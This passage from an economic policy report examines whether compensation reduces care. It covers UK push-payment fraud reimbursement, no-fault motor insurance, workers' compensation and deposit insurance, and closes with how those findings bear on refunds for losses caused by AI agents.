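In July 2019 the seven asked Pay.UK, the company that runs the Faster Payments system, to charge every firm directly connected to the system a fee on each transfer, with some exemptions, to fund all no-blame refunds. Pay.UK consulted the industry and received 41 responses, with 12 in favour, 24 against and five undecided. About two-thirds of payment firms said they wouldn't pay the fee, although the vast majority agreed that blameless victims should get their money back. Pay.UK rejected the request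 that November and published its reasons in *Overview of Pay.UK Decision* (2019).

One reason was that a shared pot weakens each firm's incentive to prevent fraud. Under the fee, a firm that made 10% of all transfers would have saved only about 10p for every £1 of refunds its controls prevented. Flat contributions to an AI fund would work the same way.

Firms would also have paid the fee on each transfer, so a firm with strong controls would have paid the same rate as one whose customers lost far more to fraud. Business customers' transfers would have helped to fund refunds that those customers couldn't claim under the code. Many opponents preferred "self-funding", in which each firm pays its own customers' no-blame refunds. Under self-funding, a firm that prevents more fraud has lower costs than its rivals and can charge less.

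Supporters of the fee argued that it would give the whole industry an incentive to reduce fraud. They expected it to bring more firms into the code and produce better data, which the industry could use to press other businesses, such as companies whose data breaches had helped criminals, to contribute. The consumer group Which? also favoured a transaction charge. Customers of firms outside the code would have gained a way to get refunds, but only by complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

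Both a shared pot and self-funding can distort decisions about blame. Pay.UK warned that firms would be tempted to declare a case blameless so that the pot would cover it. That is unfair to the other contributors, but the victim still gets a refund. Firms that fund their own refunds are tempted to blame the victim, as Murdoch had warned, so self-funding needs a stricter check on refusals than a pot does.

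Pay.UK's reasoning about incentives is sound, but it was based on opinions, mostly from firms with money at stake. Pay.UK did not measure whether the temporary pot had weakened any firm's fraud controls. It also had legal reasons to refuse, because all firms on the system share a single contract and any one of them could have blocked the change. The firms in the code later moved to self-funding.

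### What the 50:50 split changed for firms

Under self-funding, the victim's bank paid the refund, so a bank that let criminals open accounts still bore little of the cost. The reimbursement requirement of October 2024 made the firm that received the payment cover half the refund.

The change gave firms that had followed the code a weaker financial reason to stop outgoing fraud, but a much stronger one to stop incoming fraud. These firms used to refund about 64p of each pound their customers lost, and bore the full cost of those refunds. They now refund about 73p, but if the receiving firm contributes half, their own cost is about 37p. The true cost is slightly higher, because a sending firm bears the full cost of any refund that the rule doesn't require.

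Firms outside the code gained a stronger incentive to be careful, both when sending and when receiving payments. Before the rule, they refunded only 16p of each pound lost. In the rule's first year, firms across the market refunded 88% of the losses it covered, so a typical sending firm now bears about 44p of each pound of covered losses, and the receiving firm bears the same.

If the cost of refunds makes firms more careful, controls on incoming payments should have improved at all firms, and controls on outgoing payments mainly at firms outside the code.

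The accounts that firms gave Frontier Economics largely fit this. One firm outside the code had expected its annual losses to rise from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million. Its chief executive led a review of the whole process, and the firm brought in new detection models, clearer warnings, closer monitoring of incoming money, and a system for holding suspicious payments while staff investigated. An interviewee called the expected cost "the main driver behind the investment". Actual losses were around 50% below the forecast, though a cautious forecast could explain some of that gap.

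By contrast, a large firm that had signed the code said the rule hadn't changed its improvements to outgoing payments, which it had already planned. These included a new detection model and a specialist team for risky transfers. But the 50:50 split gave staff "more ammunition" when they asked for money to monitor incoming payments. Without the rule, the firm would not have taken on a major programme against "mules", people whose accounts criminals use to receive stolen money, at the same time as another large project.

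This contrast is good evidence that incentives mattered, because better technology or growing public concern would have strengthened the case for both kinds of control. The interviews are weaker evidence on whether code firms relaxed their outgoing controls. No published account describes a firm relaxing them, but a bank would be unlikely to admit this to an evaluator hired by its regulator.

Based on answers from 17 firms, Frontier Economics estimated that the policies also cost the industry an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. Of this, £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. The prevention spending is a direct measure of care, but the estimate probably overstates the rule's effect, because firms found it hard to separate this spending from investment they would have made anyway.

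Total refunds barely changed, because firms refunded a larger share of losses but there was less fraud. The change varied widely between firms, from one that paid £14 million a year less to another that paid £18 million more. One firm's extra refunds equalled 2.6% of its revenue.

The split has also given sending firms less reason to investigate claims. The sending firm decides whether to refund, but the receiving firm pays half. Suppose it would cost the sending firm £100 in staff time to show that a £150 claim was false. Investigating would save the two firms £50 between them, but the sending firm would save only £75 of the refund and lose £25 overall, so it would rather pay. Some small receiving firms have complained that larger sending firms were less willing to investigate low-value cases before refunding them.

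Publishing firms' results had much less effect than charging firms. Since October 2023 the regulator has published league tables of fraud and refunds at the largest banking groups. Firms used the tables mainly to compare themselves with competitors, and firms that ranked badly did not clearly lose more customers. A few smaller firms worried about their reputation or attention from regulators, but most interviewees discussed the tables only when prompted.

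### How much fraud fell

To estimate the change in fraud, Frontier fitted this equation to monthly losses from April 2023 to September 2025:

monthly losses = *a* + *b*₁ × transition + *b*₂ × rule + summer effects + error.

"Transition" equals 1 from January to September 2024, when firms were preparing, and 0 otherwise. "Rule" equals 1 from October 2024 and 0 before. The summer effects allow for the peak in losses from June to September. *b*₂ is therefore the average difference in losses between a month under the rule and a similar month in 2023. It was −£6.1 million, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year.

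Other reasonable ways of treating the seasons and the transition period gave falls of between £5.5 million and about £7.7 million a month. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so growth in payments doesn't explain the result. But the equation has no term for a general trend, and all firms came under the rule at the same time, so it can show that losses were lower than in 2023 but not why.

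The differences between firms are more informative. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, relative to the payments they took in. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud then cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the biggest cut was 23%, and some made none. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern. The five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

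An incentive would produce this pattern. The rule charges firms in proportion to the fraud they let through, so the firms that let through the most had the most to gain from better controls.

But some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A gang might find a weakness in one firm's sign-up process, raise its fraud rate from £200 to £400 per £1 million for a few months, and then move on. The firm's fraud rate would then halve even if the firm had done nothing. Frontier ranked firms by their rates from April to December 2023 and used the same nine months as the baseline for measuring improvement, so any bad luck in that period makes the later fall look bigger.

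TSB illustrates the problem. Its customers had the highest loss rate of any large bank in 2022, and the rate fell by nearly a quarter in 2023, although the bank's refund promise had not changed. Luck is unlikely to fully explain gaps of 25 to 40 times between firms, which probably reflect lasting differences in how firms check their customers. Researchers could reduce the bias by ranking firms on their loss rates in one period and measuring their improvement from another.

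A general trend could also have helped the worst firms most, because a firm with poor controls gains more from buying ordinary detection software than a firm that already has it. Two other policies took effect at about the same time. The regulator extended Confirmation of Payee, the name-checking service, to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. From 30 October 2024, the government also gave firms longer to hold suspicious outgoing payments.

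Frontier argues that Confirmation of Payee had most of its effect earlier, since the largest banking groups already used it for about 90% of transactions. This is reasonable for the market as a whole but less convincing for the firms with the highest fraud rates, which were mostly outside the code and may have included some that adopted the service late.

Firms' fraud rates also affect each other, because one firm's outgoing fraud is another's incoming fraud. If large banks started blocking transfers to a risky payment app, the app's incoming fraud rate would fall even if the app had done nothing. The 94% cut may therefore be partly due to the sending firms' care.

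A rise in scam attempts could also have hidden part of the rule's effect. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, counted 62% more attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions. If attempts were rising that fast, losses would have grown without better controls, and the £73 million would understate what firms achieved. BioCatch benefits when banks worry about fraud, but the growth in online payments and in AI tools for criminals makes some increase likely. Together with the firms' own accounts, the evidence supports a real increase in care, especially over incoming payments, though nobody can yet measure the size of that increase well.

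### Why the industry's figures show a rise

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that the rule has improved outcomes for victims but that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". UK Finance found that losses to APP fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and that cases rose 7%. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

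The main difference is in how the two organisations date a scam. UK Finance uses the date the firm closes the victim's claim, while the evaluation used the date the victim paid. Someone who put money into a fake investment in early 2024 and discovered the fraud in 2025 appears in UK Finance's 2025 figures, although the fraud happened before the rule took effect. This matters most for investment scams. Refundee, a claims company, found that its clients took about 18 months on average to report them, though people who need a claims company may be slower than most.

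When Frontier rearranged its own data by claim date, the fall disappeared. Claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, close to the 21% rise in UK Finance's figures once investment scams were left out, so neither dataset appears to be faulty. But it is unclear why claims rose by a fifth even without investment scams, which have the longest delay between payment and claim, while fraud by payment date fell by a fifth.

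The fall and the rise differ partly because they cover different periods. The fall is from 2023 to the first 12 months of the rule, while the rise is from the last six months of 2023 to the same months of 2025. The number of scam payments had started rising in April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above the 2023 peak, although most of the payments were small.

The six-month limit may explain another part of the fall. The evaluation counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying, and these made up 80% of the reported value in 2023. That share will have dropped if victims have since become slower to report, or if criminals have moved towards scams that take longer to discover. With no change in total fraud, it would have to drop to 63% to produce a 21% fall. That would be a very large shift, so the limit probably explains some of the fall but not all of it.

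The 2026 figures are a better test of the delay explanation. The table shows them alongside UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2025. The middle column covers the second half of 2025 and is the 2025 totals minus the first-half figures. It is approximate because UK Finance sometimes revises earlier figures.

| APP fraud by date of claim | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
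|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | £97.7m | £123.8m | £126.3m |
| All other scams | £159.8m | £195.1m | £189.7m |
| Total losses | £257.5m | £318.9m | £316.0m |
| Cases | 110,747 | 137,323 | 138,345 |

Delayed reporting can explain only part of the 22% rise. Losses to investment scams grew 29% over the year, and many of those scams may date from around the start of the rule or earlier. But losses to all other scams grew 19%, and that growth made up about half of the total increase. Victims of purchase scams usually find out within weeks, when the goods don't arrive, so nearly all the purchase scams reported in either half-year happened while the rule was in force. Losses to advance-fee scams rose 73% to £34 million, and that rise made up nearly half of the increase outside investment scams.

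The table also makes the latest rise look less alarming, because almost all of it had happened by the second half of 2025 and losses have been roughly flat since then. Losses by payment date usually peak in summer, however, so there may still have been a little underlying growth from one half-year to the next.

These figures are consistent with a fall in the rule's first year, but fraud may no longer be 21% below its 2023 level. The rule may have reduced losses once, as firms installed controls they had lacked, before criminals adapted and losses began to grow again from a lower base. If the rule also cut investment scams, claims for them should start to fall in late 2026 and 2027 as the older cases run out.

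Payment firms may have less incentive than Frontier assumes to stop the scams that victims are slowest to report. Frontier adds £18 million a year to its estimate by assuming that slow-reported scams fell as much as the others, on the grounds that firms have at least as much incentive to prevent large losses. But customers must report a scam within 13 months of the last payment to qualify for a refund, so firms may owe nothing to a victim who takes 18 months.

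### Fraud outside the rule

Firms have the strongest reason to be careful with payments they must refund, which gives criminals a reason to use other kinds. Three routes outside the refund rule grew quickly.

| Route | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International transfers | £21m lost, 3,200 claims | £60m lost, 11,900 claims |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m lost, 22,000 claims | £153m lost, 52,000 claims |
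| Transfers within the same bank | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases |

The figures for international transfers are the most suggestive. Frontier found that fraud losses on these transfers were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023 and rose sharply in 2024, around the time firms were tightening their controls on domestic payments. The same banks send both kinds of payment for the same customers, so if better technology alone had reduced domestic fraud, international fraud should have fallen too. But criminals who switch to international transfers lower the domestic figure and raise the international one, which makes the banks' extra care look more effective than it was.

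Cryptocurrency losses fit the pattern less well because they were already growing in 2023, before the regulator finalised the rule. They grew fastest during the preparation period in 2024 and have fallen slightly since the rule began. Wider growth in cryptocurrency probably explains much of the increase. The totals are rough because they come from 13 firms and exclude one whose losses were far above the rest. Many firms included cryptocurrency scams in the data behind the £73 million fall, so subtracting the growth in cryptocurrency losses from that figure would count some of the growth twice.

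Which? also singled out international transfers and transfers within one bank when it responded to the 2025 figures. The voluntary code covered same-bank transfers, but the new rule does not. A bank that holds both the victim's account and the fraudster's can see both, so it should be unusually well placed to stop these scams, but the rule gives it no financial reason to. Some of the increase may come from better records, since firms now have to separate these payments from the ones the rule covers.

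Other evidence also suggests that criminals adapt. Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), whose study Frontier cites, examined 1.19 million posts on underground forums and found that criminals talked more about ways around anti-fraud technology after firms introduced it. However, not all fraud moved. Losses to unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025.

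Whether the rule paid for itself depends on how much fraud it displaced. The £73 million fall in fraud exceeds the extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the entire £39 million rise in international losses, the net result is a loss of £10 million to £22 million. Including the £18 million fall in slow-reported scams that Frontier assumes, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoided and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

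Banks complain that the rule also overlooks the businesses through which criminals find their victims. Business Quarter reports that 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks, with each accounting for a third of losses. Neither platforms nor telecoms firms have to contribute to refunds. UK Finance, whose members would benefit, wants both to pay towards fraud prevention. It says that sharing the industry's intelligence with one major platform in a trial increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Removing one advert can prevent several payments, whereas a bank has to spot each victim's transfer separately. If removing adverts is cheaper, making banks pay for every refund encourages the more expensive form of prevention.

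## What studies of motor, workplace and other insurance found

Car, workplace and deposit insurance allow better comparisons than the UK's refund rule because American states and Canadian provinces changed their laws in different years, and some insurers have years of records on each customer. But most studies of these kinds of insurance concern physical danger, where people have reasons to be careful even if they would be compensated.

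### American no-fault car insurance

Traditionally, an American driver who negligently injures someone has to compensate them, usually through liability insurance. Under no-fault, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and the law restricts lawsuits. Massachusetts switched in 1971, and by 1975 there were 16 no-fault states. All of them still let people sue above a threshold, defined by either a sum of money or a description of the injury.

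Supporters of no-fault motor insurance hoped it would save money by keeping cases out of court. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that researchers at RAND, a non-profit institute, found that it cost more instead, because medical claims rose sharply. That is a change in what people claim after a crash, which is separate from whether no-fault causes more crashes. Economists have argued about the second question since 1982, when Elisabeth Landes concluded that the laws had increased road deaths. In 1986, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her calculations on a longer run of data and found no increase.

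Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, noticed that earlier studies had measured the combined effect of two laws, because states generally made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault. They therefore compared no-fault states only with states that also required insurance but still allowed lawsuits, using data on road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They adjusted for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and unemployment.

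No-fault was associated with about 6% more road deaths, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the United States. The increase was larger in states with tighter limits on lawsuits, as we would expect if liability makes drivers careful. Cohen and Dehejia found no sign that states had adopted no-fault in response to a sudden jump in deaths, which would have distorted the comparison. However, when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. That test used far fewer observations, so it doesn't refute the 6% estimate, but it gives it little support.

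Cohen and Dehejia also tested whether having insurance makes drivers careless. They looked only at changes in cover caused by compulsory-insurance laws, because people may buy more cover where roads are dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison between places. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, and each one-point drop was associated with about 2% more road deaths.

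If this second estimate is right, compulsory insurance should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found a fall that could have been due to chance. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful once driving uninsured became illegal. That is plausible, but it would have lowered both estimates, so it can't explain the gap between them.

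*On the Road Again* (2018), by Yakovlev and Orr-Magulick, gives some support to the view that more cover leads to more deaths. Between 1982 and 2006, American states that raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy tended to have higher death rates afterwards, other things being equal.

Other studies of no-fault have conflicting results. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also tried to allow for the reasons states adopt such laws, and found more fatal accidents under no-fault. *Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008), a Canadian doctoral thesis that reviews this research, puts their estimates at 13–14% on one measure and about 7% on another. But *Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001), a RAND study of 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976, found no rise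 in fatal accidents and no sign that drivers had become more negligent. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no effect either.

### Why the American studies disagree

Loughran combined the two laws, but that can't fully explain why he found no rise in deaths. If Cohen and Dehejia are right that both laws increased deaths, a study that combined them should have found a rise of at least 6%.

A better explanation is that the true effect is small and therefore hard to detect. Drivers risk their own bodies in a crash, and no insurer can restore a life or fully repair a spine. So in the earlier model of care, *N*, the part of the loss that money can't make good, is very large. On that model's invented curve, the chance of harm is inversely proportional to what the person stands to lose, so deaths would rise 6% if no-fault removed a little under 6% of what a driver expects to lose in a crash.

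No-fault laws also remove less of the incentive to drive carefully than they seem to, because liability insurers already paid the damages for most drivers who caused a crash under the old system. Those drivers mainly faced a higher premium afterwards, plus any damages that exceeded their cover. How much their incentives changed therefore depended on how insurers set premiums before and after the switch, which studies of state laws rarely measure.

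In 1974, in the middle of the wave of no-fault laws, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which lowered limits more in some states than in others. This and other changes on the roads at the time could easily hide an effect of a few per cent, or make one appear where there was none.

Together, the American studies make it unlikely that no-fault made drivers much more reckless, but they don't settle whether it made them slightly more reckless. Because driving is so common, even a slight effect can kill thousands of people. Cohen and Dehejia warn that deaths are only one consideration, because no-fault also reduces legal costs and insurance compensates people who would otherwise get little or nothing.

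### Quebec and the other Canadian provinces

In 1978 Quebec made a more radical change, ending lawsuits over road injuries and having a public monopoly insure everyone against those injuries. Until December 1992 the premium for this cover was flat, so drivers with bad records paid the same as careful drivers.

Rose Anne Devlin compared Quebec with neighbouring Ontario from 1966 to 1984. According to Ghazal, she found that the change increased fatal accidents by 9.6%, accidents with injuries by about 27% and accidents with only property damage by about 5%. Marc Gaudry used a different method and found increases of 7%, 24% and 9%.

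The injury figures probably overstate carelessness, because people had more reason to report a sore neck once everyone with an injury could claim. The death figures are more trustworthy, since deaths are reported whether or not anyone can claim, but two other changes complicate them. Flat premiums charged risky drivers less than premiums based on their records would have, so there may have been more of them on the road. Quebec also introduced a licence that drivers lose after collecting too many penalty points, which should have made them more careful. The province's road death rate fell by half over the next 15 years, so the estimated harm from no-fault is an increase relative to what would otherwise have happened.

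Ghazal extended the comparison to seven provinces over about 30 years. British Columbia, Alberta and New Brunswick kept lawsuits, and the other four restricted or abolished them.

| Province | Can injured people still sue? | Estimated change in fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec (from 1978) and Manitoba (from 1994) | No | 6.3% more |
| Saskatchewan (from 1995) | Only for economic loss, above an earnings threshold | 4.1% more |
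| Ontario (from 1990) | Yes, if the injury is serious enough | No significant change |

The increase was larger where the restriction was more severe, much as in the American states. With only four provinces, though, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. For example, Ontario was the only one where private companies ran the insurance system. Devlin also co-supervised the thesis, so it isn't an entirely independent check on her earlier result.

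In a separate chapter on Saskatchewan drivers who had accidents between 1988 and 2005, Ghazal found that injuries became more serious after the province introduced no-fault insurance. Since the data cover only people who had accidents, a fall in minor accidents would produce the same pattern as a rise in serious ones. From 2003 drivers could opt back into a system that allowed lawsuits, but fewer than 1% did.

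Quebec's next reform is more useful for designing a compensation fund, because it changed how people paid while leaving no-fault in place. From December 1992, each driver's two-yearly premium depended on the penalty points they had collected in the previous two years. Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, followed about 40,000 licence holders from 1983 to 1996. Annual traffic offences fell from 17.6 to 15.4 per 100 drivers, and their final estimate is that the new premiums cut offences by 15%.

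They had no control group, because the monopoly insured everybody. They also point out that police officers may have given more warnings instead of points once points cost drivers more money, which would reduce recorded offences without anyone driving better. Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l’assurance automobile*, found that accidents fell as well, which police leniency can't explain, though accidents were already declining. The timing is also consistent with drivers responding to the new pricing. Offences began to fall slightly before December, and the insurer had announced the change in August. From then on, new offences would count towards most drivers' next premium.

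Pinquet and colleagues found that drivers became more careful as penalty points brought them closer to losing their licence, even though drivers with many points are usually worse drivers and would be expected to keep offending. No insurance covers the loss of a licence, so paying for injuries without proof of fault needn't remove every personal reason to take care.

### What drivers do when the next claim costs more

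Unlike studies of whole states and provinces, insurers' records can show whether a particular driver's behavior changes as the cost to that driver of another claim rises or falls.

In France, an at-fault claim multiplies a driver's premium by 1.25 and a year without one multiplies it by 0.95. Each claim therefore makes the next one cost more in euros, so drivers who respond to money should have fewer accidents after their first. But people who have had one accident are also more likely to be bad drivers. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, developed tests that separate the effect of incentives from these differences between drivers, and found no evidence that incentives affected French drivers' claims. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour also studied French policyholders and found that one group made more effort to avoid claims when their contracts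 changed.

Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008), in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, studied the Netherlands, where penalties were steeper and varied more than in France. The insurer in their study placed drivers on a 20-step ladder. A driver on step 8 paid 50% of the standard premium. This fell to 45% after a year without a claim but rose to 80% after one at-fault claim, so the claim made the next year's premium 78% higher than it would have been. Under the French formula, the difference is about 32%. A second claim in the same year would add nothing to the premium of a driver near the bottom of the Dutch ladder, but would at least double it again for a driver at the top.

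Across 123,169 Dutch motor insurance contracts and 23,396 at-fault claims, drivers claimed less often when another claim would cost them more. This is strong evidence that drivers respond to the cost of claiming. Under the Dutch premium scale, a first claim raises the cost of another claim for some drivers and lowers it for others, and differences in driving skill wouldn't follow the same pattern.

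The change in claims is much weaker evidence that drivers drove better. Insurers know only about the accidents that drivers report, and someone who scrapes a gatepost can pay for the repair without claiming. Dutch drivers could also withdraw a claim within six months to protect their discount, and they withdrew about one in 14 of the at-fault claims in the records. Abbring and colleagues conclude that at least part of the change came from drivers not claiming for losses. How much of the rest came from safer driving is unknown.

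The French result also doesn't prove that drivers ignore incentives. Accidents are rare, so some of these tests would miss a modest change even in a large set of records. The French penalty for a claim was less than half what a Dutch driver on step 8 faced.

### New Zealand after lawsuits

New Zealand went further than any of these places. Since 1974 a state scheme has paid people injured in almost any accident, on the road, at work or at home, whoever was to blame. In return, nobody can sue for ordinary damages for an injury it covers. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners pay for most of the scheme, and taxes cover the rest.

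Ian McEwin compared New Zealand with Australia from 1970 to 1981. Ghazal reports that McEwin found 16% more fatal road accidents per head after the switch to no-fault, other things being equal. This is one of the largest estimates in the research on roads.

However, the conditions for a fair comparison were poor. The oil crisis began a few months before the scheme did, and New Zealand responded by cutting its speed limit on open roads. Road deaths then fell in the scheme's first years. The 16% figure therefore depends on how well the calculation accounts for slower traffic, more expensive petrol and changes that Australian states made themselves. The comparison covers so few places that one unusual trend in either country could change the result substantially.

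New Zealand also kept other reasons to drive carefully. The police still prosecute dangerous drivers, and courts can still award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. If deaths did rise by close to 16% despite this, liability had been preventing more deaths than the American evidence implies. Road deaths also don't show what happened in workplaces and hospitals, where the person who controls most of the danger is usually not the one who gets hurt.

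### Workplace injuries

Workers' compensation is the oldest large no-fault scheme. Between 1911 and 1920 most American states adopted it in place of lawsuits over workplace injuries.

A no-fault scheme can make employers more careful because it makes them pay more often. Suppose a £3,000 machine guard would prevent one injury that costs a worker £10,000. If workers win only one lawsuit in five, the employer expects to pay £2,000 and doesn't buy the guard. If a no-fault scheme pays 60% of every loss and charges the employer for it, the guard saves the employer £6,000 and is worth buying, even though the worker receives less than a successful lawsuit would bring.

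In research published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workers' compensation benefits and death rates across American states and industries. They found fewer deaths where benefits were higher, and estimated that without workers' compensation the rate of deaths at work would be as much as a third higher. Deaths are a good measure of safety because workers can't exaggerate them and employers can rarely hide them.

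Moore and Viscusi's estimate may partly reflect other differences between states, since those that pay generous benefits may also have stricter inspectors or stronger unions, which would save lives too. The one-third figure is the predicted effect of removing the scheme, which no state had done, so they had to project well beyond the differences they could observe. The estimate also doesn't compare no-fault compensation with a working system of lawsuits.

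Studies of the original switch from lawsuits to workers' compensation point in different directions. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths involving machinery fell when states adopted the new system, while Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. The most likely reason for the difference is who controlled the danger. A factory owner could fence off a machine, but miners worked in scattered underground rooms, where a supervisor might look in only briefly each day. Mines paid them by the tonne, so time spent propping up the roof cost them wages. Once the scheme promised their families some money after an accident, miners had a little less reason to do that work.

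For non-fatal injuries, higher benefits tend to go with more reported injuries and longer absences. The clearest evidence comes from Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin's 1995 study of benefit increases in Kentucky and Michigan. Both states raised the maximum weekly payment by more than half, which helped only high earners because low earners' benefits had never reached the old maximum. Injured high earners then stayed off work longer, by about a fifth in Kentucky, while low earners' absences barely changed.

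Those injuries had already happened, so the longer absences weren't a fall in the care that workers took to avoid them. Some of the extra time off may have been idleness, and some may have been taken by people with bad backs who could now afford to recover. A no-fault scheme can therefore reduce deaths while becoming more expensive. Judging workers' compensation by its total payments would have missed the improvement in safety.

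American workers' compensation insurers usually base a large firm's premium largely on its own claims, a practice called experience rating, while small firms pay close to the average for their industry. John Ruser found in 1985 that higher benefits raised injury rates less at large firms than at small ones. That fits the theory that firms take more care when they bear more of the cost of their own injuries, but the difference could also arise because large firms have better safety departments. Experience rating also gives employers a reason to dispute claims or discourage injured workers from making them, so some of the difference may come from fewer injuries being reported.

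### Bank deposits and the choice of supplier

Deposit insurance is a closer parallel than motor or workplace insurance to a business choosing an AI supplier. Depositors protect themselves mostly by choosing where to put their money, whereas drivers and factory workers do so by taking care as they drive or work. Similarly, a business can't see inside an AI product, but it can compare suppliers' records and switch to another.

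Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states set up funds to repay depositors when a bank failed. The funds covered banks with a state licence but not those with a federal licence, which often operated in the same town. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski used this difference in *Stealing Deposits* (2016) to compare insured and uninsured banks that faced the same local economy.

Before insurance, depositors tended to move their money out of banks that took risks. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insurance removed this pressure on the insured banks. During the First World War, when high crop prices made farm lending look safe, those banks took greater risks and drew deposits away from uninsured banks nearby. Prices collapsed after 1920, many banks failed, and by 1930 none of the eight funds was still working.

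Deposit insurance changed the behaviour of both depositors and banks. Depositors stopped checking how safe their banks were, and those checks had been keeping the banks careful. The insurance funds did little to replace them because they charged banks mainly according to the size of their deposits, so a reckless bank paid about the same rate as a prudent one. A depositor's loss is also almost entirely financial, so fear of injury gives depositors no reason to choose a bank carefully.

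The comparison has weaknesses. These were mostly small-town banks lending to farmers in an extraordinary boom, and managers who wanted to gamble may have preferred a state licence because of the insurance. The funds were also meant to prevent runs, in which frightened depositors could ruin a sound bank by all withdrawing at once. AI customers can't cause such a run, so a fund for AI harm would have no equivalent benefit to offset the loss of their scrutiny.

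### When people took less care

The evidence that insurance reduces care is strongest where people stood to lose only money. Insured depositors largely stopped choosing banks by their safety, while most estimates of insurance's effect on drivers are between zero and about 10%. These results come from different centuries and measure different things, so they can't show how much of the contrast is due to physical danger. But they agree with the theory, and with the long-standing view among health economists that insurance does little to make people careless about illness.

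Coal miners and depositors could both skip a precaution without anyone noticing, whereas factory owners and inspectors could see whether a machine had a guard. The miners' and depositors' precautions also often took only a few minutes, such as securing a roof prop or checking a bank's accounts. An excess can keep people taking such precautions, as in the builder example, but the state funds tried to guarantee deposits in full, with no excess.

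Compensation seems to reduce care more when contributions ignore the contributor's own record. Quebec is the most useful case because it kept the same no-fault cover when it switched from charging everyone alike to charging by conduct, and offences fell. State deposit insurance funds had problems with flat rates, and in Ruser's study large firms did better when they paid for their own claims. None of these findings is decisive, but they come from three different kinds of insurance.

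Insurers can also prevent losses by means other than pricing, such as refusing to cover bad risks and paying for safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, calls it a net regulatory effect when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout expects the net effect to be most favourable for rare disasters that harm outsiders, and much less favourable for small losses and harm to customers, where a firm's reputation already gives it some reason to be careful. Insurers have a mixed record. Some have underpriced risks to win business, or have helped clients complete checklists and hide information instead of becoming safer.

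The Dutch records also show a drawback of basing premiums on past claims, which is that policyholders can keep their discounts by hiding losses. A driver who pays for a dent privately looks the same to the insurer as one who never hit anything, and an employer who talks a worker out of claiming looks the same as one whose workplace is safe. Hiding a dent does little harm because the driver bears the loss. When a firm hides an injury to someone else, the victim goes uncompensated and the firm still gets the discount.

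## How far the findings apply to AI

Studies of fraud victims, drivers and employers apply much better to some of the people involved in AI harm than to others. A user who approves an agent's payments is in nearly the same position as a bank customer making a transfer. A developer whose model might cause one enormous accident has much less in common with an employer whose workers regularly injure their backs.

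### Users

People who lose money through an AI agent or a chatbot's bad advice most resemble the victims of purchase scams. Unlike a fraudster, though, an agent normally isn't designed to deceive them, and it leaves something they can check, such as an itinerary or a list of payments.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether compensation makes people less careful when they use AI. A direct test would give people an AI system that sometimes makes mistakes, promise half of them a refund for any loss, and count how often each group checks the system's work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compared 18 studies of how people use AI systems, most of which gave them wrong answers, but none of the studies varied who bore the loss.

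Theory does give a prediction. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. A right answer is worth *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working it out takes effort worth *λ*. Someone who wants the best average result accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

where the two *P*s are the chances that the AI system and the person are right. People will therefore accept answers from a system that is slightly less accurate than they are, to save effort. A refund reduces *β*, so it makes them accept a worse system.

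Suppose a correct travel booking is worth £100 to a user and a wrong one costs £400. Users who book for themselves get it right 97% of the time but spend £5 worth of effort, while an agent gets it right 94% of the time.

| Refund | User's loss if the booking is wrong | Accuracy the agent needs before the user relies on it | Does the user rely on this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400 | 96% | No |
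| All but a £100 excess | £100 | 94.5% | No |
| Full | £0 | 92% | Yes |

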